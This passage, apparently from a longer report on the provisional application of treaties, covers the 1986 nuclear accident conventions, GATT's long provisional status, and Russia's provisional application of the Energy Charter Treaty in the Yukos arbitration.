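A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout reached other countries before the Soviet government told them about the accident. On 26 September, governments meeting in Vienna adopted two treaties in response. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Notification Convention) obliges a state to warn others when an accident may send radioactive material across a border. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency (the Assistance Convention) sets rules for requesting and giving help.

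Unlike the founders of the oil-sharing scheme, the negotiators in Vienna let each state choose whether to apply the treaties provisionally, and they allowed any three states to bring either treaty into force.

### Five months from accident to adoption

Governments negotiated the conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 21 May, less than four weeks after the accident, its Board of Governors decided to convene government experts. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report on the drafting, records that experts from 62 states met from 21 July to 15 August under a Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom. They completed both texts in that time and adopted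 them by consensus.

The Board commended the texts to members on 22 September. A special session of the General Conference, where every IAEA member has a seat, opened two days later and adopted both conventions on 26 September. The Notification Convention is substantially the August draft with the dates filled in. Ministers did not renegotiate the terms, which kept the process on schedule, but anything the experts had failed to agree on over the summer was left out.

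The experts could build on two sets of guidelines that the IAEA had developed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. One covered mutual assistance in a nuclear emergency, and the other covered reporting accidents and exchanging information. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines and that they served as the basis for the Notification Convention. They were voluntary, and they did not produce a prompt warning in April. Asked what the new agreement would have changed, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

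The guidelines probably helped the drafters more than Blix's remark suggests. Delegations that already shared a list of reportable events and a vocabulary for describing them could spend the summer on the points in dispute. The Soviet Union also cooperated. From 25 to 29 August, its experts explained the accident to foreign specialists at a review meeting in Vienna, and the IAEA's General Conference thanked them.

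### How a state could take on the duties

Article 12 of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets a state consent to be bound through signature alone, through signature subject to ratification followed by ratification, or through accession. The treaty enters into force thirty days after three states have consented, whether or not they operate reactors. Article 14 of the Assistance Convention sets the same threshold and waiting period.

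The IAEA's secretariat encouraged definitive signature by making it the default. In a one-page document of 22 September, *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions at the Special Session* (1986), it asked any delegate signing subject to ratification to submit a formal note saying so. If neither that note nor the delegate's full powers mentioned ratification, the secretariat would treat the state as bound from signature. The UN Secretary-General presumes the opposite. The IAEA's default could have bound a government by oversight, but most governments were careful to avoid this. Indonesia's delegate, for example, told the conference that his country would sign at once but subject to ratification, according to the IAEA's record of the debate. About fifty states signed the Notification Convention on the first day, but only three signed definitively.

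Each treaty provides for provisional application in one sentence, in Article 13 of the Notification Convention and Article 15 of the Assistance Convention. A state may "declare that it will apply this Convention provisionally" when it signs or at any later date before the treaty enters into force for it. The depositary, the IAEA's director general, must tell all other states about each declaration.

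The sentence contains no limitation clause, so a state that wanted to stay within its existing law had to put the limit in its own declaration. It also sets no end date. Unlike the oil-sharing agreement, the Notification Convention places its duties on each "State Party" without specifying whether a provisional state counts as one. A provisional state must count as one for the duties it has declared it will apply, or its declaration would have no effect. A full party must give a year's notice to leave, but the convention has no rule on ending provisional application, so a provisional state can leave easily under the general rule.

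### Three signatures for one treaty, one for the other

Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway signed the Notification Convention definitively on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months and a day after the accident. The definitive signatures saved about four months. Without them, Finland would have been the first to consent, on 11 December, followed by the Soviet Union on 23 December and Byelorussia and Ukraine on 26 January 1987. The treaty would then have entered into force on 26 February.

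Only Norway had signed the Assistance Convention definitively, so it needed two more consents and did not enter into force until 26 February. The Soviet Union ratified on 23 December, and Byelorussia and Ukraine supplied the third and fourth consents on the same day in January. Both were Soviet republics with their own seats at the United Nations, so in practice two governments, in Oslo and Moscow, met a threshold of three states. If the two republics had not counted separately, the third consent would have been Hungary's ratification on 10 March.

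The same governments opened the two treaties for signature on the same day with the same final clauses, so the difference in speed must come from what the treaties require. Complying with the Notification Convention mainly means making telephone calls and sending data, which an executive can usually do on its own authority. A state that receives help under the Assistance Convention is supposed to grant foreign personnel immunity from arrest, lawsuits and tax, and to take over claims for damage they cause. Such promises change what people can do in domestic courts, so in many countries they need legislation.

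Norway seems to have been able to sign definitively partly because it used the treaty's opt-outs to exclude immunity from civil suits and the tax exemption for foreign personnel. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* records that Denmark signed the Assistance Convention subject to ratification and did not ratify it until 26 September 2008, twenty-two years to the day after signing. When it ratified, Denmark excluded immunity for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

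Other states also joined the Notification Convention years before the Assistance Convention. Finland accepted the first within three months and the second after four years. Sweden took five months for the first and nearly six years for the second. Canada joined the Notification Convention in 1990 and the Assistance Convention in 2002.

### Who applied the conventions early

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997), a circular that covers both treaties, reproduces declarations of provisional application by twelve states. There may have been more, because the circular omits signatories that had since dissolved, such as East Germany. The table gives the dates for the Notification Convention and any limits that each state's declaration placed on provisional application.

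| State | Applied provisionally from | In force for the state from | Approximate period | Limits in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 26 September 1986 | 24 January 1987 | 4 months | None |
| Byelorussia | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | 5 months | None |
| Ukraine | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | 5 months | None |
| China | 26 September 1986 | 11 October 1987 | 1 year | None |
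| Bulgaria | 26 September 1986 | 26 March 1988 | 1 year 6 months | None |
| Poland | 27 October 1986 | 24 April 1988 | 1 year 6 months | Not compulsory dispute settlement |
| West Germany | 26 September 1986 | 15 October 1989 | 3 years | In accordance with German law |
| United Kingdom | 26 September 1986 | 12 March 1990 | 3 years 5 months | As far as existing laws and administrative arrangements permit |
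| Greece | 26 September 1986 | 7 July 1991 | 4 years 9 months | Within existing legislation |
| Netherlands | 27 October 1986 | 24 October 1991 | 5 years | Only once the treaty applied to at least one other state |
| Algeria | 24 September 1987 | 15 February 2004 | 16 years 5 months | None |
| North Korea | 29 September 1986 | Never | Still a signatory only | None |

Several of the states with no limit on provisional application, including the Soviet Union and China, separately rejected compulsory dispute settlement.

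West Germany, the United Kingdom and Greece each wrote itself a limitation clause. These clauses probably made little difference to other states under the Notification Convention, since it is hard to think of a statute that stops a government from warning its neighbours about fallout. They mattered more under the Assistance Convention, because they would have allowed the three governments to withhold any immunity that their own law did not already provide. The Netherlands dealt with the same problem more precisely by excluding the paragraph on claims and compensation from its provisional application of the Assistance Convention.

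The Dutch condition about another state meant the Netherlands would not be the only country to apply the treaty. It had no effect, because the Notification Convention was in force for three states by the time thirty days had passed.

Some of the declarations were less carefully drafted. Byelorussia and Ukraine accepted the obligations "until their ratification", and Poland likewise promised provisional application only until it ratified. But each convention entered into force for a new party about a month after ratification. On a literal reading, Poland's provisional duties ended on 24 March 1988 and its full duties began on 24 April, so it had no duties for the month between. Poland very probably did not intend this, and another government would have had a good argument that the declaration covered the gap. The Soviet Union and Bulgaria avoided the problem by promising provisional application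 until the conventions entered into force for them.

Algeria and North Korea show what can happen when nobody has to renew provisional application. Algeria delayed for sixteen years and, unlike late signatories of the oil-sharing agreement, did not have to explain why. North Korea declared in 1986 that it would apply both conventions "in view of the urgency of the question of nuclear safety", but it has never ratified either. Unless it has notified the other states that it does not intend to join, it has had a provisional duty to report nuclear accidents for about forty years, though it is doubtful that other states could rely on it to do so.

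It can also be hard to find out which states are provisionally bound. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* gives a starting date for only six of the twelve states in the table, and the Soviet Union and China are among those without one.

### What entry into force changed in Europe

On 27 October 1986 the Notification Convention was in force with three full parties: Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway. The duty to give warning falls on the state where the accident happens or whose operator causes it, so the treaty's usefulness depends on which states with reactors have accepted it. Of the three parties, only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations.

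The declarations of provisional application therefore did more for Europe than entry into force. They brought in the Soviet Union, where the last accident had happened, together with Bulgaria, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany, all of which had nuclear power stations. But France, which had more nuclear power stations than any other country in western Europe, had neither ratified nor declared provisional application, and nor had Belgium, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland or Yugoslavia. If a French reactor had released a radioactive cloud in 1987, France would have had no duty under the convention to warn anyone, though it might have had one under an agreement with a particular neighbour.

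Non-parties did benefit, because a state that has accepted the Notification Convention must warn every state that an accident "may" physically affect, whether or not that state has joined. In practice, Spain would have been entitled to expect a warning from the British government. But because Spain was only a signatory, it would have been in a weak position to claim a breach if no warning came.

Finland, Sweden and Hungary became parties by April 1987, but most of the others took years. Of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the Soviet Union ratified in December 1986 and China in September 1987. The United States followed on 19 September 1988, France on 6 March 1989 and the United Kingdom on 9 February 1990. If the negotiators had required all five to consent, the treaty would have entered into force in March 1990 at the earliest, more than three years later than it did.

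Ratification dates alone can mislead about when a state became bound. The United Kingdom was the last of the five to ratify, but it had been provisionally bound since the first day. The United States had not declared provisional application, so it had no binding duty to give notice for just over two years. France had no such duty for two and a half years.

One likely reason governments took so long over the Notification Convention, which mostly required them to pass on information, is that many handled the two conventions as a package. The United States, France, the United Kingdom, West Germany, Greece and the Netherlands each deposited their consents to both on the same day. The harder treaty may well have delayed the easier one. Finland and Sweden handled them separately and became parties to the Notification Convention within about six months of signing.

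Low priority was probably another reason for slow ratification. According to the IAEA's record of the special session, Belgium's delegate praised the agency for drafting the conventions so quickly and thought they could be a model for other dangerous sectors, such as the chemical industry. Belgium did not ratify either convention until 4 January 1999.

The low threshold did give the IAEA its tasks under the treaty, regardless of the number of parties. These include relaying notifications, keeping a list of national contact points and staffing its own contact point around the clock. These arrangements could already be in place when later states joined. Many eventually did, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now counts 136 parties.

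### What the drafters left out

The Notification Convention applies to fewer accidents than its title suggests. Under Article 1, the accident must involve a listed kind of facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or the use of radioactive sources in medicine. A release of radioactive material must have occurred or be likely. It must also have crossed a border or be capable of crossing one, and it must be a release that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state.

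The convention does not define that last phrase, and the state with the accident is the first to judge whether it applies. The Los Angeles Times reported on the eve of adoption that a number of governments feared such wording could excuse delay and secrecy. The Soviet account of Chernobyl supports their concern. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who had led the Soviet investigation, told reporters in Vienna that his government was late because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross its borders. Under the convention, other states could reply that the release plainly "may" have crossed a border, whatever Moscow believed. But a government that made the same misjudgement could still defend its delay, and its neighbours would still learn of the accident late.

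The list omits nuclear weapons, so states have no duty to notify others of an accident with a warhead or fallout from a weapons test. Under Article 3, they "may" notify others of accidents outside the list, but they don't have to. The list does not exclude military activity as such, because it includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which, read literally, covers a reactor in a submarine.

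India objected to this when it signed on 29 September. It wanted a "full-scope" convention that covered accidents from any source, civil or military, since fallout does equal damage wherever it comes from. When it ratified in January 1988, it said the convention had "serious and inherent defects" because it treated nuclear-weapon states differently from the rest. Italy declared on signing that Article 1 was unsatisfactory because it covered only accidents with consequences across a border, and that states should give notice of every accident, including those with only domestic effects. Saudi Arabia later raised both India's and Italy's objections.

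The five nuclear-weapon states responded with voluntary pledges. Britain declared on signature and ratification that it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and affected states of an accident to military facilities or equipment not covered by Article 1 if the accident had, or might have, cross-border consequences. Egypt and Sri Lanka, which interpreted Article 1 in light of the pledges, described all five as offers to notify "on a voluntary basis".

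India gave these pledges as its reason for joining despite its objections. It called them a "solemn assurance" that the five would notify all accidents, and said its policy was to give public declarations of state policy "equal validity with other international commitments." That interpretation is generous, because a public declaration binds a state in international law only if the state shows that it intends to be bound, and phrases such as "in practice" and "on a voluntary basis" suggest the opposite. India also seems to have thought the pledges were wider than they were. As Egypt and Sri Lanka described them, they did not cover accidents without consequences abroad, so they did not address Italy's complaint.

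The treaty's narrow scope was due at least as much to the need for consensus as to haste. The experts considered other proposals for its scope, which their chairman sent to the Board with the agreed text, and a longer negotiation might have brought more of them in. But because the experts worked by consensus, each of the nuclear-weapon states could block a wider duty, and each had a lasting reason to keep weapons accidents secret. Another year of talks would not have removed that reason, and might have weakened the pressure from Chernobyl on all of them. Anyone drafting a duty to report AI incidents quickly would face the same choice between wider scope and consensus when deciding whether to cover military systems.

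The drafters also left out inspection. The state that had the accident reports its cause, the size of the release and the measures taken, and the IAEA passes this information on. Nobody has a right to visit the site or check the figures. A draft resolution before the special session, recorded by the IAEA, asked states to examine binding safety standards for nuclear plants and whether IAEA staff should verify compliance, but the conventions include neither the standards nor the verification.

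The text provides for compulsory dispute settlement, but states can opt out. If consultations do not settle a dispute within a year, any party to it can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A state may declare when it signs or joins that this procedure does not bind it, and the others are then not bound towards it either. The Soviet Union, China, France and the United States opted out, as did India. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only the United Kingdom accepted the procedure. If the Soviet Union had concealed a second accident, Denmark could have accused it of breaking a treaty in force but could not have taken it to court over the treaty without Soviet consent.

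The Assistance Convention's drafters weakened its central duty. A party that receives a request for help must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms, but it may decide to send nothing. The United States added that it would expect reimbursement unless it said otherwise. States could also opt out of the rules on immunities and on claims, and many did. France rejected both sets of rules, along with compulsory dispute settlement.

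### Goiânia

The first serious radiation accident after both conventions had entered into force took place in Goiânia, Brazil, in September 1987. Scavengers broke open a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had abandoned. People handled the highly radioactive caesium-137 powder inside and carried it from house to house before anyone recognised it. Four people died within weeks.

Brazil had signed both conventions on 26 September 1986, subject to ratification, and one of its ambassadors had been a vice-chairman of the drafting group. By the time of the accident it had neither ratified either treaty nor declared provisional application, so it had no duty to notify or cooperate under either one. It owed only a signatory's general duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

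Ratification would probably not have changed Brazil's duty to give notice. Article 1 of the Notification Convention lists medical radiation sources, including their storage and disposal, so it covers machines like the clinic's. But Goiânia is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, and the contamination was local. Without a release that could matter to another state, even a full party would have had no duty to report the accident. Italy had complained about this gap, and no shortcut to entry into force could have closed it.

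The Assistance Convention is a better test. It applies to any "radiological emergency", and a party can ask for help even if the accident has no effects abroad. Brazil had only signed the convention, so it could not use that right. If it had declared provisional application, it could have asked other participants for help and expected a prompt answer, though not necessarily help. At the end of September 1987 the convention was in force for at least nine states, including the Soviet Union, Japan and Hungary, but none in the Americas. The United States joined a year later and Argentina in 1990.

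The drafters had, however, provided for states in Brazil's position. Article 2 requires the IAEA to respond to a request from any party or IAEA member by making its own resources available, passing the request to states that may be able to help, and coordinating the assistance if asked. Brazil was a member, so it could use this route without ratifying the convention. Foreign doctors and radiation specialists did go to Goiânia, but this is weak evidence that the convention worked, because the IAEA and friendly governments could have sent them without it.

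The lack of ratification mattered more to the people who went to help. Brazil had no duty under the convention to protect them from lawsuits, arrest or tax, or to take over claims if their treatment or clean-up work did damage. They had to rely on Brazilian law, separate arrangements or goodwill. Brazil could have taken on these duties by declaring provisional application, if its constitution allowed the government to do so before Congress approved the treaty. When Brazil ratified both conventions on 4 December 1990, it did not opt out of any of the rules on immunities and claims.

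## The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade: provisional for 47 years

Algeria applied the Notification Convention provisionally for sixteen years before ratifying it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the main rules of world trade after the Second World War, stayed provisional for 47 years. Governments began applying it on 1 January 1948 and expected a permanent trade organisation to take over its rules soon afterwards. That organisation never came into being, and GATT was still provisional when the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995.

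### Why the founders did not wait

In 1947 governments were working on a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO), a planned counterpart to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They also negotiated a first set of tariff cuts in Geneva. They wrote the cuts into GATT, along with general rules to stop governments from undoing them by other means, such as import quotas. Under Article XXIX, the charter's provisions would replace most of these rules on the day the charter entered into force.

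The negotiators asked delegations what they would have to do to put GATT into force. According to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, a chapter of its guide to GATT law, several replied that definitive entry into force might take a long time. The negotiators wanted the tariff cuts to start sooner, partly to give the world "early proof" of their benefits. They also had good reason not to ask parliaments for new laws yet, since this would have delayed acceptance and could have prejudged the charter negotiations, which were still under way.

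Their solution was a side agreement, the Protocol of Provisional Application, dated 30 October 1947. It committed eight governments (Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) to apply GATT from 1 January 1948, provided that all eight signed by 15 November 1947. They did, and fourteen others accepted the Protocol. Chile joined through a similar protocol in September 1948, bringing the number of "contracting parties", GATT's term for its members, to 23.

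### What the Protocol required

The Protocol obliged governments to apply Parts I and III of GATT in full. Part I contained each country's tariff commitments and the rule that a trade advantage given to one country must go to all members. Part III dealt mostly with procedure, including how members would meet and act together.

Part II contained the rules most likely to conflict with domestic laws, such as the rules on discriminatory taxes, import quotas and subsidies. Governments had to apply Part II only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation".

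The word "existing", which the similar clause in the 1974 energy agreement lacks, set a cut-off date. In August 1949 the chairman of the contracting parties ruled that it meant legislation in existence on 30 October 1947, so the clause did not cover a protectionist law passed in 1948. For countries that joined later, the cut-off was normally the date of their own accession protocol. Otherwise they might have had to amend laws passed before they finished negotiating, which the founders had not had to do. But a country joining in 1980 could therefore keep protectionist laws from the previous three decades, while a founder could not.

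### Brazil's taxes on imported goods

Brazil's law 7404 of 1945 taxed some imported products more heavily than similar Brazilian ones. Article III of GATT, which is in Part II, forbids this. When the contracting parties examined the law in 1949, Brazil's delegate explained that only the Brazilian Congress could change the rates. A working party concluded that the taxes were contrary to Article III but that Brazil could keep them as long as it applied GATT only provisionally.

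Brazil could even amend the law, as long as it did not widen the absolute gap between the two rates. Suppose the tax was 10 on a Brazilian product and 16 on the imported equivalent. Brazil could raise the rates to 14 and 20, which would keep the gap at 6, but it could not double them to 20 and 32, because the gap would grow to 12.

Brazil succeeded because its law left the government no choice. In 1949 the contracting parties agreed that the exemption covered only mandatory legislation, meaning laws that imposed requirements "which cannot be modified by executive action". If a government could comply with Part II under its existing powers, it had to. Several later claims failed this test.

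| Country | Measure | Year | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Rules linked to foreign family allowances | 1952 | The government had already exempted a country that did not fully meet the law's requirements |
| Norway | Limits on apple and pear imports | 1989 | A 1934 law allowed the King to restrict imports but did not require it |
| Thailand | Limits on cigarette imports | 1990 | The law let officials grant import licences |
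| United States | State rules on distributing alcohol | 1992 | The federal government had not shown that it lacked power to override the state laws |

In a 1950s dispute over its farm-marketing laws, West Germany argued that an old law did not have to be mandatory to qualify for exemption. Several delegations replied that if every action under an old law were exempt, Part II "would have no binding force". Most contracting parties rejected the German argument, but in 1959 they gave West Germany a waiver for some of its restrictions.

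A 1984 panel narrowed the exemption further. Since 1891, American copyright law had restricted imports of certain books printed abroad. In 1976 Congress set the restriction to expire on 1 July 1982, but when the date came it postponed the expiry. The European Communities complained. The panel treated the 1976 amendment as a step towards compliance and ruled that the exemption was a "one-way street". Once a country had brought an old law closer to GATT's rules, it could not move back, even to where the law had stood in 1947.

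The panel reasoned that the exemption was meant to be temporary. That was a sensible way to limit a clause with no end date, but countries still did not have to repeal old laws they had left unchanged, or even report them. When the contracting parties asked for lists in 1955 and 1958, six countries named protected laws and seven said they had none. Norway named none of the measures it relied on three decades later.

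### Sixty days' notice

Under paragraph 5 of the Protocol, any government could leave on sixty days' written notice. Only four did: China in 1950, Lebanon and Syria in 1951, and Liberia in 1953.

One reason is that a government could not use withdrawal to drop only a few inconvenient tariff commitments. The drafters understood withdrawal to mean giving up the whole arrangement. If a country left to protect its steel industry, for instance, all its exporters would lose their rights to the tariff cuts other members had promised.

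US Secretary of State Dean Rusk described this bargain in testimony that appears in the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Analysis of Certain Issues Raised by the General Agreement on Tariffs* (1970). The United States gave other countries access to its market in return for access to theirs. If it went back on a commitment, it could offer equivalent tariff cuts on other goods, or the injured country could withdraw concessions of equal value. A government under pressure from one industry therefore had less drastic options than leaving, and it could also ask for a waiver, as West Germany did.

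Members also benefited from GATT every time a shipment crossed a border, whereas the oil-sharing scheme would have helped its members only in a serious shortage. Easy exit is probably less dangerous to a regime that provides regular benefits and can withhold them from a state that leaves.

### Borrowed staff and a growing membership

The Havana conference completed the ITO charter in March 1948, but few governments accepted it. By the end of 1950 only Liberia had done so unconditionally, while Australia had accepted on the condition that Britain and the United States did too. On 6 December 1950 the US State Department announced that it would not submit the charter to Congress again. This effectively ended the ITO and left only the provisional agreement.

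GATT's founders had not designed it as an organisation. Article XXV provided only that representatives of the contracting parties would meet "from time to time" and could act jointly. The staff came from an Interim Commission that the Havana conference had set up to prepare for the ITO. The WTO's *Institutions and Procedure* recounts that the Commission met only once, in 1948. Its staff began working for the contracting parties that year and worked exclusively for them from January 1951.

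The Commission existed on paper for more than forty years. After 1950 its executive committee met only four times, three times to appoint a new head and once to wind up. GATT's director-general also had to be the Commission's executive secretary so that the secretariat could sign contracts and take part in the UN pension fund.

The contracting parties built up the rest of the GATT's institutions through decisions and practice. Working parties examined complaints in the first years, and by 1952 panels were doing so too. Panel reports required adoption by the contracting parties, and some, such as a 1993 report on European banana imports, were never adopted. In 1960 the contracting parties created a permanent council to handle business between their annual sessions. They had attempted something more formal in 1955, when they agreed on a treaty for an Organization for Trade Cooperation, but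 it never received enough acceptances to enter into force.

GATT's contracting parties held further rounds of tariff negotiations, starting at Annecy in 1949. At Torquay in 1950–51, 38 countries agreed to about 8,700 tariff concessions. New members joined through protocols modelled on the Annecy protocol, which also provided for provisional application. By 1978 GATT had 84 contracting parties, according to the United Nations' *The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization (ICITO) and the General*.

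Some newly independent countries had an even looser status. In 1960 the contracting parties recommended that members continue to apply GATT informally to trade with former colonies for two years, while the new governments decided whether to join. They granted every request for an extension and dropped the time limit in 1967.

### Why GATT stayed provisional

GATT could have entered into force without the ITO. Article XXVI required acceptances from listed governments that accounted for 85 per cent of the group's external trade. On the figures adopted in 1955, with Japan included, the United States had 20.1 per cent and the United Kingdom 19.8 per cent, so either alone could block entry into force.

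Neither had to use that power, because almost no governments definitively accepted the Agreement. The WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration* records only two that did, Liberia in 1950 and Haiti in 1952. Liberia withdrew in 1953, leaving only Haiti, which accounted for 0.1 per cent of the trade.

The contracting parties returned to the question in 1955, 1965, 1977 and 1990. In 1955 they tried to make definitive acceptance easier by letting governments keep their exemption for old laws. In return, a government would have to list the main laws concerned, and the contracting parties would annually review its progress in changing them. No government accepted on these terms.

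Governments had little reason to accept the agreement definitively. Its obligations were already binding, so definitive acceptance would have brought few new benefits. It would have opened old laws to annual scrutiny and, under Article XXXI, lengthened the notice for leaving from sixty days to six months. A small country's acceptance would have had no effect until the largest traders accepted too.

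The Protocol had no deadline like the one in the oil-sharing agreement, so provisional application could continue indefinitely without a vote. People also stopped paying attention to the distinction between provisional application and entry into force. Strictly speaking, the agreement never came into force, but the preface to GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986) states that it "came into force on 1 January 1948".

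The agreement's provisional status did not stop governments from negotiating large tariff cuts, settling disputes and admitting dozens of members. But it allowed an exemption to last decades longer than its drafters intended and, in the United States, led to a continuing argument about whether Congress had ever agreed to the rules.

### What Congress had and had not approved

The United States accepted the Protocol as an executive agreement. Congress had given the President power to cut tariffs by agreement with other countries, but Part II went well beyond tariffs. Because the Protocol limited Part II to what existing laws allowed, the United States could begin applying GATT without a vote in Congress, and Congress did not vote on GATT as a whole for decades.

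Instead, Congress avoided taking a position. In its trade act of 1951, as reproduced in Justia's *General Agreement on Tariff and Trade unaffected* (2020), Congress said that the act did not indicate "the approval or disapproval by the Congress" of GATT. It repeated the disclaimer in 1958, according to the statutory notes published by Counsel Stack. The trade lawyer John H. Jackson still had to begin his examination of GATT's status, *The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in United States Domestic Law* (1967), by asking whether GATT was part of domestic law.

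In 1970, the Senate Finance Committee's staff objected that officials treated GATT as "the law" and cited it whenever Congress considered protecting a domestic industry, even though Congress had never approved it. By the staff's own dates, governments completed GATT in 1947, before they had finished the ITO charter. This contradicts the staff's claim that GATT was created to fill the gap left by the ITO's failure, a claim that makes GATT look like a way around Congress from the start. The objection is stronger for the years after December 1950, when the executive knew the charter would not go back to Congress and continued to apply GATT anyway.

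Congress could, however, have passed a law requiring withdrawal, which would have taken only sixty days' notice. Instead, it kept renewing the President's power to negotiate tariffs, and in 1979 it approved a set of agreements from a later GATT round, as OpenJurist's *19 USC 2503* shows. Congress knowingly tolerated GATT, which is a weaker form of consent than voting for it.

By 1992 the US government itself accepted that GATT was part of federal law. In the dispute over alcohol, it agreed with Canada that GATT generally overrode inconsistent state laws. The panel used this against the United States, reasoning that state laws the federal government could override were not mandatory. The United States did not block the report but recorded a formal reservation about that reasoning.

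### The replacement in 1995

On 15 April 1994, governments meeting in Marrakesh signed the agreement establishing the WTO. They did not repeat the 85 per cent threshold for entry into force, and a conference in December set the date as 1 January 1995.

The new agreement included an updated version of the old rules, called GATT 1994, which bound every WTO member definitively. As SUNS's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* shows, the updated version left out the parts of the accession protocols that dealt with provisional application and existing legislation, which ended the general exemption for old laws. The original GATT continued alongside the WTO for one year to give governments time to move to the new system, and provisional application stopped at the end of 1995.

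This time the US government asked Congress to approve the whole package. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar, argued that it was a treaty and needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Justice Department's *Whether Uruguay Round Agreements Required Ratification as a Treaty* (1994) concluded that an ordinary Act of Congress was enough. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government GATT Shows Progress in Congress* reported that the House of Representatives passed the legislation by 288 votes to 146. The Senate also approved it. Congress had now voted for the general trade rules that the United States had applied since 1948.

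## The Energy Charter Treaty and Yukos: liability under a treaty never ratified

Under GATT, governments argued with one another about which existing laws were exempt from their provisional commitments, and the loser risked little more than some tariff concessions. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 limited provisional application in a similar way, but it let private investors contest that limit before arbitrators who could award damages. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it, to pay about $50 billion to three shareholders in the oil company Yukos.

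According to the final act published with the *Energy Charter Treaty* (European Energy Charter Conference, 1994), the negotiators wanted to promote East-West industrial cooperation through legal safeguards for investment, transit and trade. The treaty opened for signature in December 1994 and, according to a law review article by Belz, entered into force in April 1998, after thirty signatories had ratified it. Provisional application covered the years in between and continued after 1998 for signatories that had still not ratified.

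### Article 45

Under Article 45(1), each signatory agrees to apply the treaty provisionally until it enters into force for that signatory. A government therefore took on the treaty's duties by signing. Under a limitation clause in the same sentence, the duty applies only "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent with" the signatory's constitution, laws or regulations.

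Article 45(2) let a state opt out by declaring, when it signed, that it was "not able to accept provisional application". That state was not bound by Article 45(1), but neither it nor its investors could claim the benefits of provisional application. It still had to apply Part VII, on the treaty's institutions, as far as its own laws allowed.

Russia filed no such declaration. Gazzini (2010), in *Provisional Application of the Energy Charter Treaty*, argues that a state that files none can still rely on the limitation clause, because the two paragraphs of Article 45 work independently. He also argues that only domestic law that existed at signature counts, although the article lacks the word "existing", which set the cut-off in GATT's Protocol.

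Under Article 45(3), a signatory can end provisional application by notifying the depositary that it does not intend to become a party, and the notice takes effect after sixty days. But the state must go on applying the treaty's rules on investment protection and dispute settlement for another twenty years to investments that investors from other signatories made during provisional application. An annex exempts a few signatories, including Germany, from this twenty-year obligation.

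The Russian government sent the treaty to parliament for ratification in August 1996, but parliament never approved it. In August 2009 Russia gave notice that it would not become a party, and its provisional application ended that October, almost fifteen years after it had signed. Investments that companies from other signatories made in Russia during provisional application remain protected until October 2029. If such a company had built one Russian power plant in 2005 and another in 2012, and Russia had seized both in 2020, the company could have claimed under the treaty only for the first.

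Without the tail, the company would have no claim for either plant, because Russia seized both after provisional application ended. The tail prolongs the duty in Article 45(1), so the limitation clause presumably continues to apply too.

### The claim and the awards

Yukos was once Russia's largest private oil producer. In 2003 and 2004 the authorities opened criminal investigations, froze its assets and demanded about $10 billion in additional tax. They then auctioned its main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft later acquired at a discount of more than 60 per cent, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026). Yukos went bankrupt in August 2006.

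Three of Yukos's shareholders had begun arbitration against Russia in 2004. Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum were Cypriot companies, and Yukos Universal was registered in the Isle of Man. They relied on Article 26, in which each state gives its "unconditional consent" to arbitrate disputes with investors from other member states. Russia objected that Russians controlled all three companies, but under the treaty a company's nationality depends only on which country's law it is organised under.

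Russia's more serious objection was that it had never agreed to arbitrate. If Article 26 did not apply provisionally, the arbitrators had no power to hear the case, whatever Russia had done to Yukos. On 30 November 2009, about three months after Russia's notice, the tribunal ruled that it had jurisdiction. The notice did not remove that jurisdiction, because Russia had taken the measures against Yukos, and the shareholders had filed their claims, while the treaty still applied provisionally.

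In its final awards of July 2014, the tribunal found that Russia had used tax demands to bankrupt Yukos, solely to remove its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a potential political opponent of President Putin and to acquire the company's assets. The tribunal awarded $39.97 billion to Hulley, $8.20 billion to Veteran and $1.85 billion to Yukos Universal (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2021).

The arbitration had its legal seat in The Hague, so Russia could ask the Dutch courts to annul the awards. The Hague District Court annulled them in 2016, and the Hague Court of Appeal reinstated them in 2020. The two courts disagreed about the limitation clause.

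### How much of the treaty the clause can remove

Under the shareholders' all-or-nothing reading, a signatory is exempt from the whole treaty if its law forbids provisional application as such, and otherwise must apply all of it provisionally. Russia's article-by-article reading exempts a signatory only from the treaty duties that its law contradicts.

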